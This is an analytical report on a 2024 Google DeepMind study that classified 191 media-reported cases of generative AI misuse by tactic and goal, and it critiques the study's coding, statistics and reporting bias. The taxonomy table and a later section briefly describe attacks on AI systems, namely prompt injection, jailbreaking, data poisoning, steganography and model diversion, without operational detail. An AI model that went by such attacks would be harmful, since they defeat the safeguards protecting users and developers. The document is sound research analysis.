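# How often generative AI misuse tactics appeared in media reports, 2023–2024

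## How the study gathered and classified its cases

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. People have used them to clone a relative's voice for a fraud, or to fill social media with invented supporters of a cause. In June 2024, six researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, all parts of Google, published *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 191 cases of misuse from media reports of January 2023 to March 2024 by the tactic involved, and found that impersonation of real people was the most common. The results cover only that period, and AI systems have changed a great deal since, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of AI risks, still cites the study.

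Earlier research on malicious use largely relied on hypothetical scenarios to forecast what bad actors might do. Several public databases had also begun to record AI harms, among them the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository (for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. These databases cover all kinds of AI and focus on the resulting harm. Marchal and colleagues looked more narrowly at what people did with, or to, generative AI systems. This distinction matters for designing safeguards, because a cloned voice and a fabricated photograph of a riot may mislead the same voter in much the same way, but a control on voice cloning will not prevent the photograph.

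### What counted as misuse

Marchal and colleagues based their definition of misuse on a 2022 article about AI crime by Taís Fernanda Blauth, Oskar Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter. They defined it as the deliberate use of generative AI by individuals or organisations to carry out or assist actions that may lead to harm. The definition also covers attacks on generative AI systems. It excludes accidents, as well as harm from a model's own limitations where no actor is discernible, such as when a chatbot invents a fact or produces biased output.

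This definition of misuse is wider than the everyday one. The act has to be deliberate and potentially harmful, but the actor need not mean any harm, break a law or even violate the tool's terms of service. The definition covers security researchers who probe a model for weaknesses, although Marchal and colleagues label their goal "benevolent" and treat several other goals, including profit, parody and influencing opinion, as not inherently adversarial.

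Some of the paper's examples fit poorly with its exclusion of accidents. Its example of privacy compromise, an attack that exposes private information from training data, is a headline about Samsung banning ChatGPT from company devices after a leak. A leak is not obviously an attack. The paper also lists fake legal filings, generated to save labour, as fabricated evidence. Whether such a filing is misuse or an accident seems to depend on whether the person who filed it knew the contents were false, and a news report may not show that.

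### From media reports to 191 cases

The researchers first reviewed academic literature and reports from outside academic publishing, and drew an initial set of categories from them. They then collected media reports to test the categories and add to them.

The team collected the reports through two searches. The first used a proprietary social listening tool, which monitors online content for chosen subjects. It drew on millions of sources, including the social platforms X and Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. The team did not name the tool or publish its queries, so outsiders cannot repeat this search. The second was a manual search of news sources and blogs for articles from 1 January 2023 to 5 March 2024. The team published the keywords for this search, which paired terms for the technology ("deepfake", "generative AI", the names of models such as Midjourney and Claude) with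 terms for misuse ("harass", "victim", "malicious", "fake"). This choice of keywords inevitably shaped what the team found.

After the team removed duplicates and reports that fell outside the definition, 191 cases remained. The abstract gives this as approximately 200 "observed incidents" and the introduction as 200 "media reports". These are not quite the same, because the paper describes each report as documenting one or more instances of misuse. An article about a single fraud and an article about a whole trade in "undressing" apps could therefore each have entered the dataset as one item. The paper contains no rule for dividing up reports that cover many instances. When Marchal and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, they changed the subtitle from "Insights from Real-World Data" to the more exact "Insights from Media Data".

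Two authors independently read every report and noted the tactics in it. They revised the categories when they found patterns that the first draft had missed, and discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. Where the reports gave enough detail, they also recorded the actor, the target, and the goal. They described the goal as "an educated guess" based on the context journalists gave. They assigned each case one primary goal, even when they could see more than one.

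### How far others can check the coding

Discussing cases until both readers agree is a common way to produce a single set of labels, but the final labels don't show how often the readers disagreed beforehand. The paper reports no agreement statistic, which would have measured this.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between coders that corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). For example, if two coders each applied the label Impersonation to a quarter of the cases at random, they would agree on 62.5% of cases (0.25² + 0.75²). If they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be about 0.73, which is respectable but much less impressive than the raw figure. Without such a measure for the 191 cases, readers cannot tell whether coders found it easy to distinguish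 similar tactics or had to argue at length about them.

Other incident studies have measured agreement between coders. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, calculated agreement on a random sample of 150, using the labels coders chose before any discussion. The Jaccard index is a different measure, suited to coders who may attach several labels to one incident. It divides the number of labels that the coders share by the number that any of them used. If one coder writes "Sockpuppeting" and the other writes "Sockpuppeting" and "Scaling and Amplification", the index is one half. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, reports a mean index of 0.71 for three coders, though on only five incidents.

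Publishing the coded cases would have been another remedy, since sceptical readers could then have coded them afresh. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which also relied on two coders and consensus, printed the complete coding of its 499 incidents in an appendix. Marchal and colleagues released no such list with their paper. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024), the summary Google DeepMind posted in August 2024, doesn't link to one either, and no later release has come to light. Outsiders have only the aggregate tables and dozens of examples in the footnotes and appendices. The examples show how the categories were applied in particular instances, but there are too few to rebuild the totals.

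### The taxonomy

Marchal and colleagues divide tactics into exploitation, where the actor uses what a system can do, and compromise, where the actor attacks the system, its safeguards or its training data.

| Group | Tactic | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: human likeness | Impersonation | Takes on a real person's identity and acts in that person's name |
| | Appropriated Likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness or other identifying features |
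| | Sockpuppeting | Creates invented online personas or accounts |
| | Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Makes sexually explicit material with an adult's likeness |
| | Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Makes sexually explicit material that depicts children |
| Exploitation: things other than people | Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or images of events |
| | Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's intellectual property without permission |
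| | Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes the result off as real |
| Exploitation: use of the content | Scaling and Amplification | Automates or multiplies the production or spread of content |
| | Targeting and Personalisation | Tailors content to particular people or audiences |
| Compromise: the model | Prompt injection | Manipulates a model's instructions to get unauthorised output |
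| | Adversarial input | Alters an input slightly so that the model makes an error |
| | Jailbreaking | Bypasses a model's safety restrictions |
| | Model diversion | Turns a model to a purpose its developer did not intend |
| | Model extraction | Obtains the inner details of a proprietary model |
| | Steganography | Hides a message in a model's output |
| Compromise: the data | Poisoning | Corrupts training data to change a model's behaviour |
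| | Privacy compromise | Exposes private information from training data |
| | Data exfiltration | Obtains the training data itself without authorisation |

This report counts nine compromise tactics, as the paper's tables do, although the paper's text gives the number as eight and does not explain the difference. The paper describes prompt injection as a form of adversarial input, so an earlier draft may have treated the two as one, but that is a guess. The grouping has also caused some confusion. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) lists steganography and model extraction as attacks on data, while the original table lists them as attacks on the model. These differences have little effect on the overall count, because nearly all the compromise cases were demonstrations by researchers.

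The likeness tactics need more care because they make up a large part of the total. Marchal and colleagues separate them by whether the person in the output is real or invented, whether the person is shown statically or appears to act, and how the output is used. A real person who appears to act counts as Impersonation. A static depiction of a real person, such as a synthetic photograph of a celebrity in a country they have never visited, counts as Appropriated Likeness. An invented person who acts in the world, such as a fake expert with a social media account, counts as Sockpuppeting.

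The authors put NCII and CSAM in their own categories, outside this scheme, although either may involve a real or an invented person, static or acting. They did so because of the harm such material does and because platform enforcers generally prohibit it however it is used. The two categories can also overlap. In the text, the authors discuss AI-generated nude images of high school students as a form of NCII, although their table restricts NCII to adults. In the appendix, they label bullying with such images as both NCII and CSAM.

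The scheme has no name for an invented person in a static image. If that person is part of a made-up scene, the case seems to fall under Falsification. This label is easy to misread, because a faked video of a politician is a falsification in ordinary English but not in the taxonomy. Falsification covers fabricated events, places, objects and documents, and the taxonomy groups it with depictions of things other than people. Examples include the false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly unsettled the stock market, and synthetic images that people passed off as scenes from the war between Israel and Hamas. A picture of a real politician in a compromising situation is Appropriated Likeness, and a fake recording of the same politician making abusive remarks is Impersonation. The figure for Falsification therefore does not measure deepfakes of people.

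### Two cases through the scheme

On 2 February 2024, Hong Kong authorities confirmed a fraud against a multinational company, which turned out to be the British design firm Arup. Fortune (2024) reported a few days later that a finance worker had sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video conference in which the worker was the only real participant. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported in May that the employee had overcome some initial suspicion and made 15 transfers, and that Arup had confirmed the use of fake voices and images.

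Marchal and colleagues include this case and put the loss at $25 million. Under their classification, it is Impersonation with fraud as the goal, because the fraudsters posed as the chief financial officer and other real employees and gave orders in their names.

The paper's text describes Impersonation as acting on a person's behalf "in real time", which may not fit this case. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, police believed that the conference was a recording, which the fraudsters had generated from public video clips and voice samples of the officer. The employee and the fraudsters did not interact on the call. After it ended on some pretext, the remaining instructions came by instant message. If "real time" meant a live exchange, the video would not qualify. But the shorter definition in the paper's table has no such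 condition, and its example is a set of robocalls in the cloned voice of President Biden, automated messages that in all likelihood involved no live exchange either. The working test therefore appears to be whether the fake person does something, such as give an order or make a demand, and the case clearly meets it. Similar fraud has continued, and *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) described a US case of November 2026 that involved fake executives and lawyers.

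A single case can involve more than one tactic, so the study counted more tactics than cases. For example, a news report might describe a network of fake accounts, each with a generated face and biography, that post automatically in support of a government. The report yields one case but two tactic codings. One is Sockpuppeting, because the people are invented, and the other is Scaling and Amplification, because automation multiplies their posts. The study's table of tactics by goal holds 249 codings for the 191 cases, or about 1.3 per case.

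A tactic's share therefore depends on whether it is calculated from codings or cases. A tactic with 50 codings would make up 20% of all codings but occur in 26% of cases. Each case has only one goal but may have several tactics, so in a table of goals by tactics, the fake network counts twice under the goal of influencing opinion, while the Hong Kong fraud counts once under fraud.

### Where the boundaries are judgement calls

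In an appendix, Marchal and colleagues list "strategies", their term for recurring combinations of a goal with one or more tactics, and give the codes for each. When the entries are compared, some are hard to reconcile with the three questions.

For instance, a robocall in which a politician's cloned voice gives voters misleading information about an election is coded as Impersonation, but one in which the voice addresses voters in their own language is coded as Appropriated Likeness. The voice is equally active in both. The difference is presumably that the politician's own campaign made the second call, and people can't impersonate themselves, but none of the three questions asks about consent. Similarly, among harassment cases, the authors code a fake clip of a celebrity making racist statements as Impersonation, and a fake clip of a voice actor reading out their own home address as Appropriated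 Likeness. In both clips a real person appears to speak, and another pair of coders could reasonably have given them the same label.

Disputes like this mostly move cases from one tactic to another within the likeness group. They could change Impersonation's lead over the group's other tactics, but they would have little effect on the group's overall prominence.

The clearest inconsistency is in how the appendix classifies recreations of dead people. It lists recreating a dead victim to plead for a cause as Impersonation, with the goal of influencing opinion. It lists making a video of a dead person narrating how they died as Sockpuppeting, with the goal of reach, meaning to put a message before as many people as possible. But Sockpuppeting is for invented people, and these videos, which TikTok creators made in August 2023, gave voices to real children who had died or gone missing. The scripts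 were far from anything the children had said, but that is true of most impersonations and so doesn't justify classing the children as invented characters.

The plea for a cause was a gun control campaign. On 14 February 2024 two activist groups, March For Our Lives and Change the Ref, launched a website that let the public send members of Congress recordings in the recreated voices of shooting victims. One victim was Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting at Parkland, Florida, and whose parents founded Change the Ref. His message says that his parents used AI to recreate his voice, according to Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024).

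The campaign seems to have deceived no one about who was speaking, but it still fits the definition of Impersonation because it used recordings to act in a real person's name. Marchal and colleagues count it as misuse because the dead cannot consent to how others use their likeness. They discuss the campaign under the goal of reach in the body of the paper but place the same kind of plea under influencing opinion in the appendix, although their rule allows each case only one primary goal.

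## How often each tactic appears

Impersonation is the most common tactic, with 55 of the study's 249 tactic codings. Scaling and Amplification, Sockpuppeting and Falsification follow with around 30 each. Marchal and colleagues published a bar chart of the tactics and a table of how often each tactic served each goal. The table gives totals for the goals but not for the tactics, so the tactic totals below are this report's own calculations, as are the percentages.

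| Tactic | Codings | Share of 249 codings | Share of 191 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22% | 29% |
| Scaling and Amplification | 34 | 14% | 18% |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12% | 16% |
| Falsification | 29 | 12% | 15% |
| NCII | 22 | 9% | 12% |
| Appropriated Likeness | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 11 | 4% | 6% |
| CSAM | 9 | 4% | 5% |
| Targeting and Personalisation | 5 | 2% | 3% |
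| Counterfeit | 3 | 1% | 2% |
| All nine compromise tactics | 30 | 12% | at most 16% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because some cases involve several tactics. Its percentages are correct only if the coders recorded each tactic no more than once per case. The compromise figure is an upper limit, since one case could involve two compromise tactics.

### Shares of codings and shares of cases

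In the paper's text, Marchal and colleagues give Scaling and Amplification 13% of "reported cases" and Falsification 12%. These figures match the tactics' shares of codings, 13.7% and 11.6%, although 13.7% should round up to 14%. As shares of the 191 cases, they would be 18% and 15%. The chart that Marchal and Xu posted in August 2024 shows "relative frequency" and puts Impersonation at "over 20%", which also fits its share of codings (22%) better than its share of cases (29%). The 29% figure is the better measure of how much of the reported misuse involved Impersonation.

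The percentages for goals have the same problem. Each is the number of times a goal was coded divided by 249, but Marchal and colleagues attribute 27% of reported cases to influencing opinion, 21% to profit and 18% to fraud. Iyer and The Decoder's *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models* both repeated those figures as shares of cases.

Dividing by 191 instead corrects the error for tactics but not for goals, because the table doesn't show which codings belong to the same case. The 66 codings for influencing opinion could come from as many as 66 cases, with one tactic each, or as few as 20, because the most common tactic for that goal, Impersonation, has 20 codings and each must belong to a different case. The goal's true share of cases is therefore between 10% and 35%. The range is 7% to 27% for profit and 12% to 24% for fraud.

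The extremes are unlikely, but modest differences in the number of tactics per case would nearly erase opinion's lead over fraud. If opinion cases involved 1.5 tactics on average and fraud cases 1.1, there would be about 44 opinion cases and 41 fraud cases. Profit's lead over fraud, 51 codings to 45, is even less secure. A website that mass-produces fabricated articles for advertising revenue receives two codings, one for Falsification and one for Scaling and Amplification, while a scam advertisement with a fake celebrity receives one.

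Marchal and colleagues report that nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation rather than compromise. This holds whether one counts codings or cases. Exploitation makes up 88% of codings, and at most 30 of the 191 cases can have involved a compromise tactic, so at least 161 (84%) involved only exploitation.

### How firm the order is

Summaries of the study usually put human likeness first. THE Journal's *Researchers Provide Taxonomy of Gen AI Misuse* (2024) listed impersonation, sockpuppeting and non-consensual intimate imagery among the most prevalent tactics, and Iyer singled out the first two. This is right for the likeness tactics as a group. The five tactics account for 137 codings, or 55% of the total, and would still account for 51% without CSAM.

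Between 79 (41%) and 137 (72%) of the cases involved human likeness. The range is wide because some cases have more than one coding. There are 58 more codings than cases, so up to 58 of the 137 likeness codings could be additional codings for a case that already has one. Most cases probably involved human likeness, but the published tables don't prove this.

The usual summary is misleading as a ranking of individual tactics. Scaling and Amplification is second, ahead of Sockpuppeting, and Falsification has more codings than NCII. Marchal and colleagues mention Scaling and Amplification, along with Falsification, as prominent right after the likeness tactics, but shorter accounts tend to omit them. Within the likeness group, the paper lists Appropriated Likeness before NCII, although its table has 20 codings for the first and 22 for the second.

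Leaving out Scaling and Amplification is partly justified because it mostly describes how people spread something rather than what they made. It appears in 11 entries of the appendix on strategies, and in ten of them it accompanies another tactic, such as Sockpuppeting in a romance scam with many fake suitors. Impersonation, which describes what people made, is the only tactic in all ten entries where it appears.

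The second, third and fourth most common tactics, Scaling and Amplification (18%), Sockpuppeting (16%) and Falsification (15%), are too close to rank. If the 191 cases were a random sample of all misuse, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/191). For Scaling and Amplification, this is about 5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 23%. The shares for Sockpuppeting and Falsification are well inside that range.

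The margin of error for the gap between two shares is wider than the margin for either share alone. In an election-polling example from Pew Research Center, it is 16 points for the gap and 8 for a single share. Scaling and Amplification differs from Falsification by five cases, which is within the margin for that gap of between 10 and 16 cases, depending on how often the two tactics occurred together. Impersonation leads Scaling and Amplification by 21 cases, which is more than the margin of about 18.

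The calculation assumes a random sample, which the study did not have. As the American Association for Public Opinion Research explains in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the margin applies only where every participant had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a given act of misuse reached the news and then turned up in the researchers' searches. The calculation therefore cannot confirm that Impersonation is the most common tactic beyond these reports, but it does show that the middle rankings would be uncertain even with ideal sampling. Different coding could also change the order. If another pair of coders had not applied the Scaling and Amplification label to just four of the reports that received it, Sockpuppeting would be second.

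### What the tactics were for

Four goals account for four fifths of the codings, and a different mix of tactics served each of them.

| Goal | Codings | Share of codings | Main tactics (codings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Impersonation (20), Falsification (14), Sockpuppeting (12), Appropriated Likeness (12) |
| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | Scaling and Amplification (14), NCII (11), Falsification (9), Sockpuppeting (8) |
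| Fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Impersonation (22), Scaling and Amplification (7), Sockpuppeting (4) |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | Compromise tactics (28) |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | NCII (8), CSAM (4), Impersonation (3) |
| Reach | 9 | 3.6% | Intellectual property infringement (3) |
| All others, including unclear | 25 | 10.0% | |

The last row includes four codings each for parody and for terrorism and extremism, and three each for child abuse and cyberattacks. Marchal and colleagues also defined market manipulation and surveillance as goals, but neither has any codings. They call harassment the fourth most common goal, which is correct only if research is left out.

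Impersonation is the most common tactic because of its use in fraud and politics, which account for 42 of its 55 codings. The fraud cases include advertisements in which fake celebrities promote cryptocurrency schemes, and calls that imitate the voice of a relative or senior colleague to ask for money. The political cases include a fake broadcast in which Vladimir Putin appears to declare martial law. Impersonation was rare when the goal was to profit without outright fraud, with only two codings. People with that goal more often mass-produced articles, books and product advertisements, or sold sexual imagery.

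Profit was the goal in half of the 22 NCII codings, and harassment was the goal in eight. In most of the profit cases, people sold explicit videos of celebrities or charged customers to "undress" someone in a photograph. The targets in the harassment cases were all female and included high school students, journalists and celebrities.

Some of the political cases promoted a candidate rather than attacking an opponent. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled the sheriff's campaign website with fabricated favourable news stories, and the staff of an Argentine presidential candidate produced images of the candidate as a soldier in battle. Marchal and colleagues call this "image cultivation" and code each case as both Appropriated Likeness and Falsification.

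Marchal and colleagues write that most cases in the dataset involved emotionally charged synthetic images on divisive political topics, and The Decoder repeated this. That conflicts with the table, because at most 66 of the 191 cases aimed to influence opinion. The authors may have meant most of the opinion cases, but that is doubtful too. In their appendix, they code such images as Falsification, which has 14 codings under that goal, compared with 20 for Impersonation.

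Removing the research column leaves 212 codings of misuse outside research. Impersonation then rises to 25% and influencing opinion to 31%, and the order of the exploitation tactics stays the same.

### Images, text, audio and video

Another table in the paper has 258 entries, each linking an exploitation tactic to one kind of output. A fake profile with a generated photograph and a generated biography therefore counts twice.

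| Tactic | Audio | Video | Text | Image | All links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 28 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting | 7 | 6 | 18 | 17 | 48 |
| Scaling and Amplification | 4 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 44 |
| Falsification | 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 34 |
| NCII | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Appropriated Likeness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| CSAM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
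| Targeting and Personalisation | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeit | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All exploitation tactics | 51 | 43 | 78 | 86 | 258 |

Audio and video make up 49 of the 56 links for impersonation, but only 45 of the 202 for all other tactics combined. From early 2023 to early 2024, people thus mainly used cloned voices and synthetic video to pose as someone real, and mostly used generated images and text for the other tactics.

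These totals are a poor measure of how common each tactic was. Sockpuppeting ranks second in this table, ahead of Scaling and Amplification, only because its 31 codings have 48 links. Impersonation has almost as many links as codings, which is surprising because a convincing video of a person speaking usually needs a fake voice as well. The coders probably recorded such videos only under video, in which case the table understates how often impersonators used synthetic audio.

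### Attacks on AI systems

Prompt injection was the most common way to attack a system, with 11 of the 30 compromise codings. Jailbreaking and poisoning had four each, data exfiltration had three, and the other five tactics had one or two each. Researchers testing for weaknesses accounted for 28 of the 30.

Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks, and neither resembles a conventional cyberattack. Nightshade, which the coders recorded as poisoning, is a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures to damage any model trained on them. FreedomGPT, which they recorded as model diversion, is a chatbot that offers uncensored answers. They classified the goal of both as subversion, meaning opposition to the advantage of powerful people or institutions.

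The figure of 28 may be slightly too high. Both codings for privacy compromise list research as the goal, but the paper's example of that tactic is the Samsung leak. If the Samsung report is one of the 191 cases, the coders counted a company's data leak as a research demonstration.

### How the press reported the ranking

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Report from Google Researchers Finds Impersonation Is the Most Likely Way Generative*, wrote that fake images, video and audio of people were almost twice as common as the next most common misuse, which was using text-based tools such as chatbots to falsify information. BOOM's *Political Deepfakes Outpace Cyber Attacks In AI Misuse* made the same comparison.

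The ratio matches Impersonation to Falsification, which were coded 55 and 29 times (1.9 to 1). The rest of the description does not match the tables. Falsification ranks fourth, not second, and Impersonation leads the second-ranked tactic by only 1.6 to 1. Falsification is also not mainly text-based, with 16 links to images and 12 to text. If "fake images, video and audio of people" means all five likeness tactics, they outnumber Falsification by nearly five to one.

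It is easier to support Criddle's opening claim that deepfakes of politicians and celebrities were far more common than AI-assisted cyberattacks. Cyberattacks were coded as a goal only three times, while Impersonation was coded 55 times. The Impersonation count also covers private individuals, such as relatives and colleagues, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

Other accounts contain smaller errors. Discover Magazine's *Google Researchers Reveal The Myriad Ways Malicious Actors Are Misusing Generative AI* gave the sample as more than 200 reports. It also named profit as the most common goal after impersonation and improper influence, although impersonation is a tactic, not a goal. The Decoder's headline called opinion manipulation the "biggest threat", but the study counted how often each goal appeared and did not measure harm, so the Hong Kong fraud has the same weight in the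 totals as a parody clip.

404 Media, whose articles were part of the sample, objected that the counts don't show the scale of some misuse. It had reported on one person who made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities and earned money from them on Patreon, but a story like that is a single case in a dataset built from media reports.

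## What a sample of media reports can and cannot show

The study's counts show how often each tactic appeared in the reports the team found. They don't reliably show how often people used each tactic, because some uses are much more visible than others and so more likely to enter the dataset.

Suppose that people use tactic *t* on *N*ₜ occasions, and that each occasion has a probability *r*ₜ of becoming a case. The expected number of cases is *N*ₜ × *r*ₜ. Leaving aside cases with several tactics, the tactic's expected share of the reports is:

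share of tactic *t* = *N*ₜ*r*ₜ / (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂ + … + *N*ₖ*r*ₖ)

If *r* is the same for every tactic, it cancels out, and even a tiny sample gives the right shares on average. If *r* differs between tactics, the result is reporting bias. The figures in this example are invented:

| Tactic | Uses | Chance of a report | Reports | Share of uses | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos of politicians | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 | 1% | 83% |
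| AI-written phishing emails | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99% | 17% |

Impersonation has 1.6 times as many codings as Scaling and Amplification. If a use of Impersonation was more than 1.6 times as likely to enter the dataset as a use of Scaling and Amplification, then Scaling and Amplification was really more common. Impersonation has 11 times as many codings as Targeting and Personalisation, so reversing their order would take a more than 11-fold difference in that likelihood.

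In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and warned that such data typically reflect what gets reported more than how often incidents occur. Journalists favour surprising or controversial stories, and harms that nobody has yet clearly described tend to go unreported. The researchers therefore compared similar incidents within the database and made no claims about how common different AI harms are.

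### From event to dataset

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. The biases at these stages multiply. If one tactic has an 80% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, 26% of the first tactic's uses reach the database but only 1.6% of the second's, a 17-fold difference. The paper covers AI incidents in general, so it takes some inference to say which tactics in the media study are filtered out at each stage.

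Media can report only misuse that someone has detected, so a sample of reports misses tactics that work only while unnoticed, such as Sockpuppeting, Poisoning and Steganography, and much of Scaling and Amplification and of Targeting and Personalisation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that people used AI in more ways than journalists and fact-checkers expected. People used it to reword messages so that copies looked like independent posts, and to tailor propaganda to narrow audiences. Even when such persuasion succeeds, there may be no event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists subtle persuasion among the harms that incident collections probably undercount for this reason.

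Some misuse is easy to notice but hard to attribute to AI. An AI-written scam email looks like any other scam email, whereas a politician's denial of having made a speech immediately raises the suspicion of a deepfake. According to Columbia Engineering, researchers estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, and found that attackers mainly used it to correct typos and grammar rather than to change their strategies. That was a year after the study's period, but it shows how common a misuse can become without its targets being able to recognise it. The cases missing from media reports because nobody identified the use of AI are therefore mostly text: Scaling and Amplification, Targeting and Personalisation, and some forged documents. Deepfakes are easier to attribute to AI, even when their makers are unknown. Richards and colleagues found that 80% of the database entries in which neither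 the developer nor the deployer of the AI system was known involved deepfakes.

The next filter is whether a record survives. A fake political video leaves copies wherever people share it, but a phone call in a cloned voice usually leaves only the victim's memory. This filter removes private Impersonation, and NCII and CSAM that people share in closed groups and then delete. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates. The police investigation was hampered because officers recovered no images. The case became widely known anyway because parents organised and pressed the school to respond.

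Many victims never disclose what happened. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and a complaint may not lead to a news story. Fraud accounts for 22 of the 55 Impersonation codings, so reporting bias probably hides a great deal of Impersonation too.

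Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, so media reports miss prompt injection, data exfiltration and model extraction when the attacker is a criminal rather than a researcher. Mengesha and colleagues found a sign of this in Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. Of the security incidents recorded at large financial firms, about 87% in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. They think it unlikely that nearly every attack succeeded, and more likely that the firms dealt with failed attacks internally.

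Which media reports enter the sample depends on how the researchers search. The study's published keywords include "deepfake" but not "fraud", "scam", "phishing" or "malware". The effect of these omissions is hard to judge because the manual search's misuse terms include words as broad as "use", "content" and "data", which appear in almost any article. The omissions would matter more if the researchers read only the top results for each pair of search terms, but the paper does not specify whether they did.

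The list of technology terms probably introduced more bias. "Deepfake" is the only listed term that describes a typical product of misuse, so an article about a fake video could match without mentioning generative AI, while one about phishing emails had to include a phrase such as "AI-generated" or name a listed model. An article that described a fraud only as "AI voice cloning" would not match. The team's other search, with the social listening tool, may have filled some of these gaps.

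The keywords are also in English, apart from the names of models. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and other actors. The habits of individual collectors also affect what gets recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven entries about police use of a single gunshot-detection product, and suspected that this reflected the interests of a few prolific editors.

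The last filter is whether a report fits the study's scope, which excludes accidents but includes demonstrations by researchers. Researchers publish the prompt injections and jailbreaks that criminals would hide, so demonstrations fill categories from which earlier filters have removed most real attacks. Among the exploitation tactics, this filter most affects Scaling and Amplification and intellectual property infringement, because both overlap with ordinary commercial use and a coder has to decide whether harm may follow.

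### The authors' own caveats

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets often prioritise sensational incidents and those that directly affect human perception, and that misuse of human likeness may attract more attention than other kinds. They expect the data to under-represent covert attacks and misuse that involves no human audience, such as using AI to disguise malicious code so that it evades filters. As a remedy, they propose pooling anonymised incident data, as the aviation industry does.

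They also describe the study as a snapshot. It selected cases by the date of the report rather than the date of the misuse, and Mengesha and colleagues note that articles often follow an incident by months or even years. The study therefore missed some misuse from early 2024 that was reported after the study period. It also ended before the US presidential election of November 2024, an important limitation because influencing opinion was the most frequently coded goal. Most of the cases involved models that took text prompts, and Marchal and colleagues expected new patterns of misuse once models could also take images and video as input.

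In their August 2024 summary, Marchal and Xu added that the dataset allows no comparison with manipulation done without generative AI, such as conventional image editing or content farms staffed by people. They wrote that anecdotal evidence suggested these traditional methods were still more common. The 22 codings for Impersonation in fraud therefore don't show what share of impersonation fraud involved AI.

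### The objection from 404 Media

The study's remarks on sensational stories suggest that misuse of human likeness may be over-represented in media reports. In its July 2024 article on the study, 404 Media agreed that relying on news reports introduces bias, but argued that non-consensual intimate imagery is under-reported despite all the coverage, partly because pornography is still taboo and publications hesitate to write about it.

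404 Media also argued that no newsroom could keep up with the number of instances. The Telegram and 4chan communities that first shared the AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift were active before that story broke in January 2024, and 404 Media reported that they had posted non-consensual intimate images every day since. Its reporters did not write about each image because they would have had no time for anything else.

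The same tactic can be both over-reported and under-reported, depending on the victim. The first fake nude images of a world-famous singer are big news, while the thousandth set of images of a less famous person gets much less coverage.

Counting media reports could get the order of the tactics wrong, as well as the totals. The ranking would hold if every report represented the same number of instances, but a report on an NCII forum may represent tens of thousands of images and a report on a corporate fraud only one video call. 404 Media concluded that research of this kind is probably right in direction and wrong only about scale, but its own argument doesn't support that much confidence.

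### What counts as one

The ranking depends on what is measured. The Hong Kong fraud and the Patreon account with 53,190 non-consensual images each count as one case. The Patreon account is tens of thousands of times larger by number of items, but the Hong Kong fraud involved far greater recorded financial losses.

Counting items would favour tactics that produce a lot of material, chiefly NCII and Scaling and Amplification. Spam is an extreme example. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) is a single entry in an incident monitor, but it covers more than half of the world's spam.

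Counting victims would give more weight to cases with large audiences, such as celebrity scam advertisements and robocalls. The result would also depend on whether a victim is anyone who saw the material or only someone who believed it. The Patreon account would count for less, because its creator made many images of each person. Counting financial losses would probably keep Impersonation first because of its role in fraud. But it would put NCII and CSAM near the bottom, and few people would accept that as a ranking of harm.

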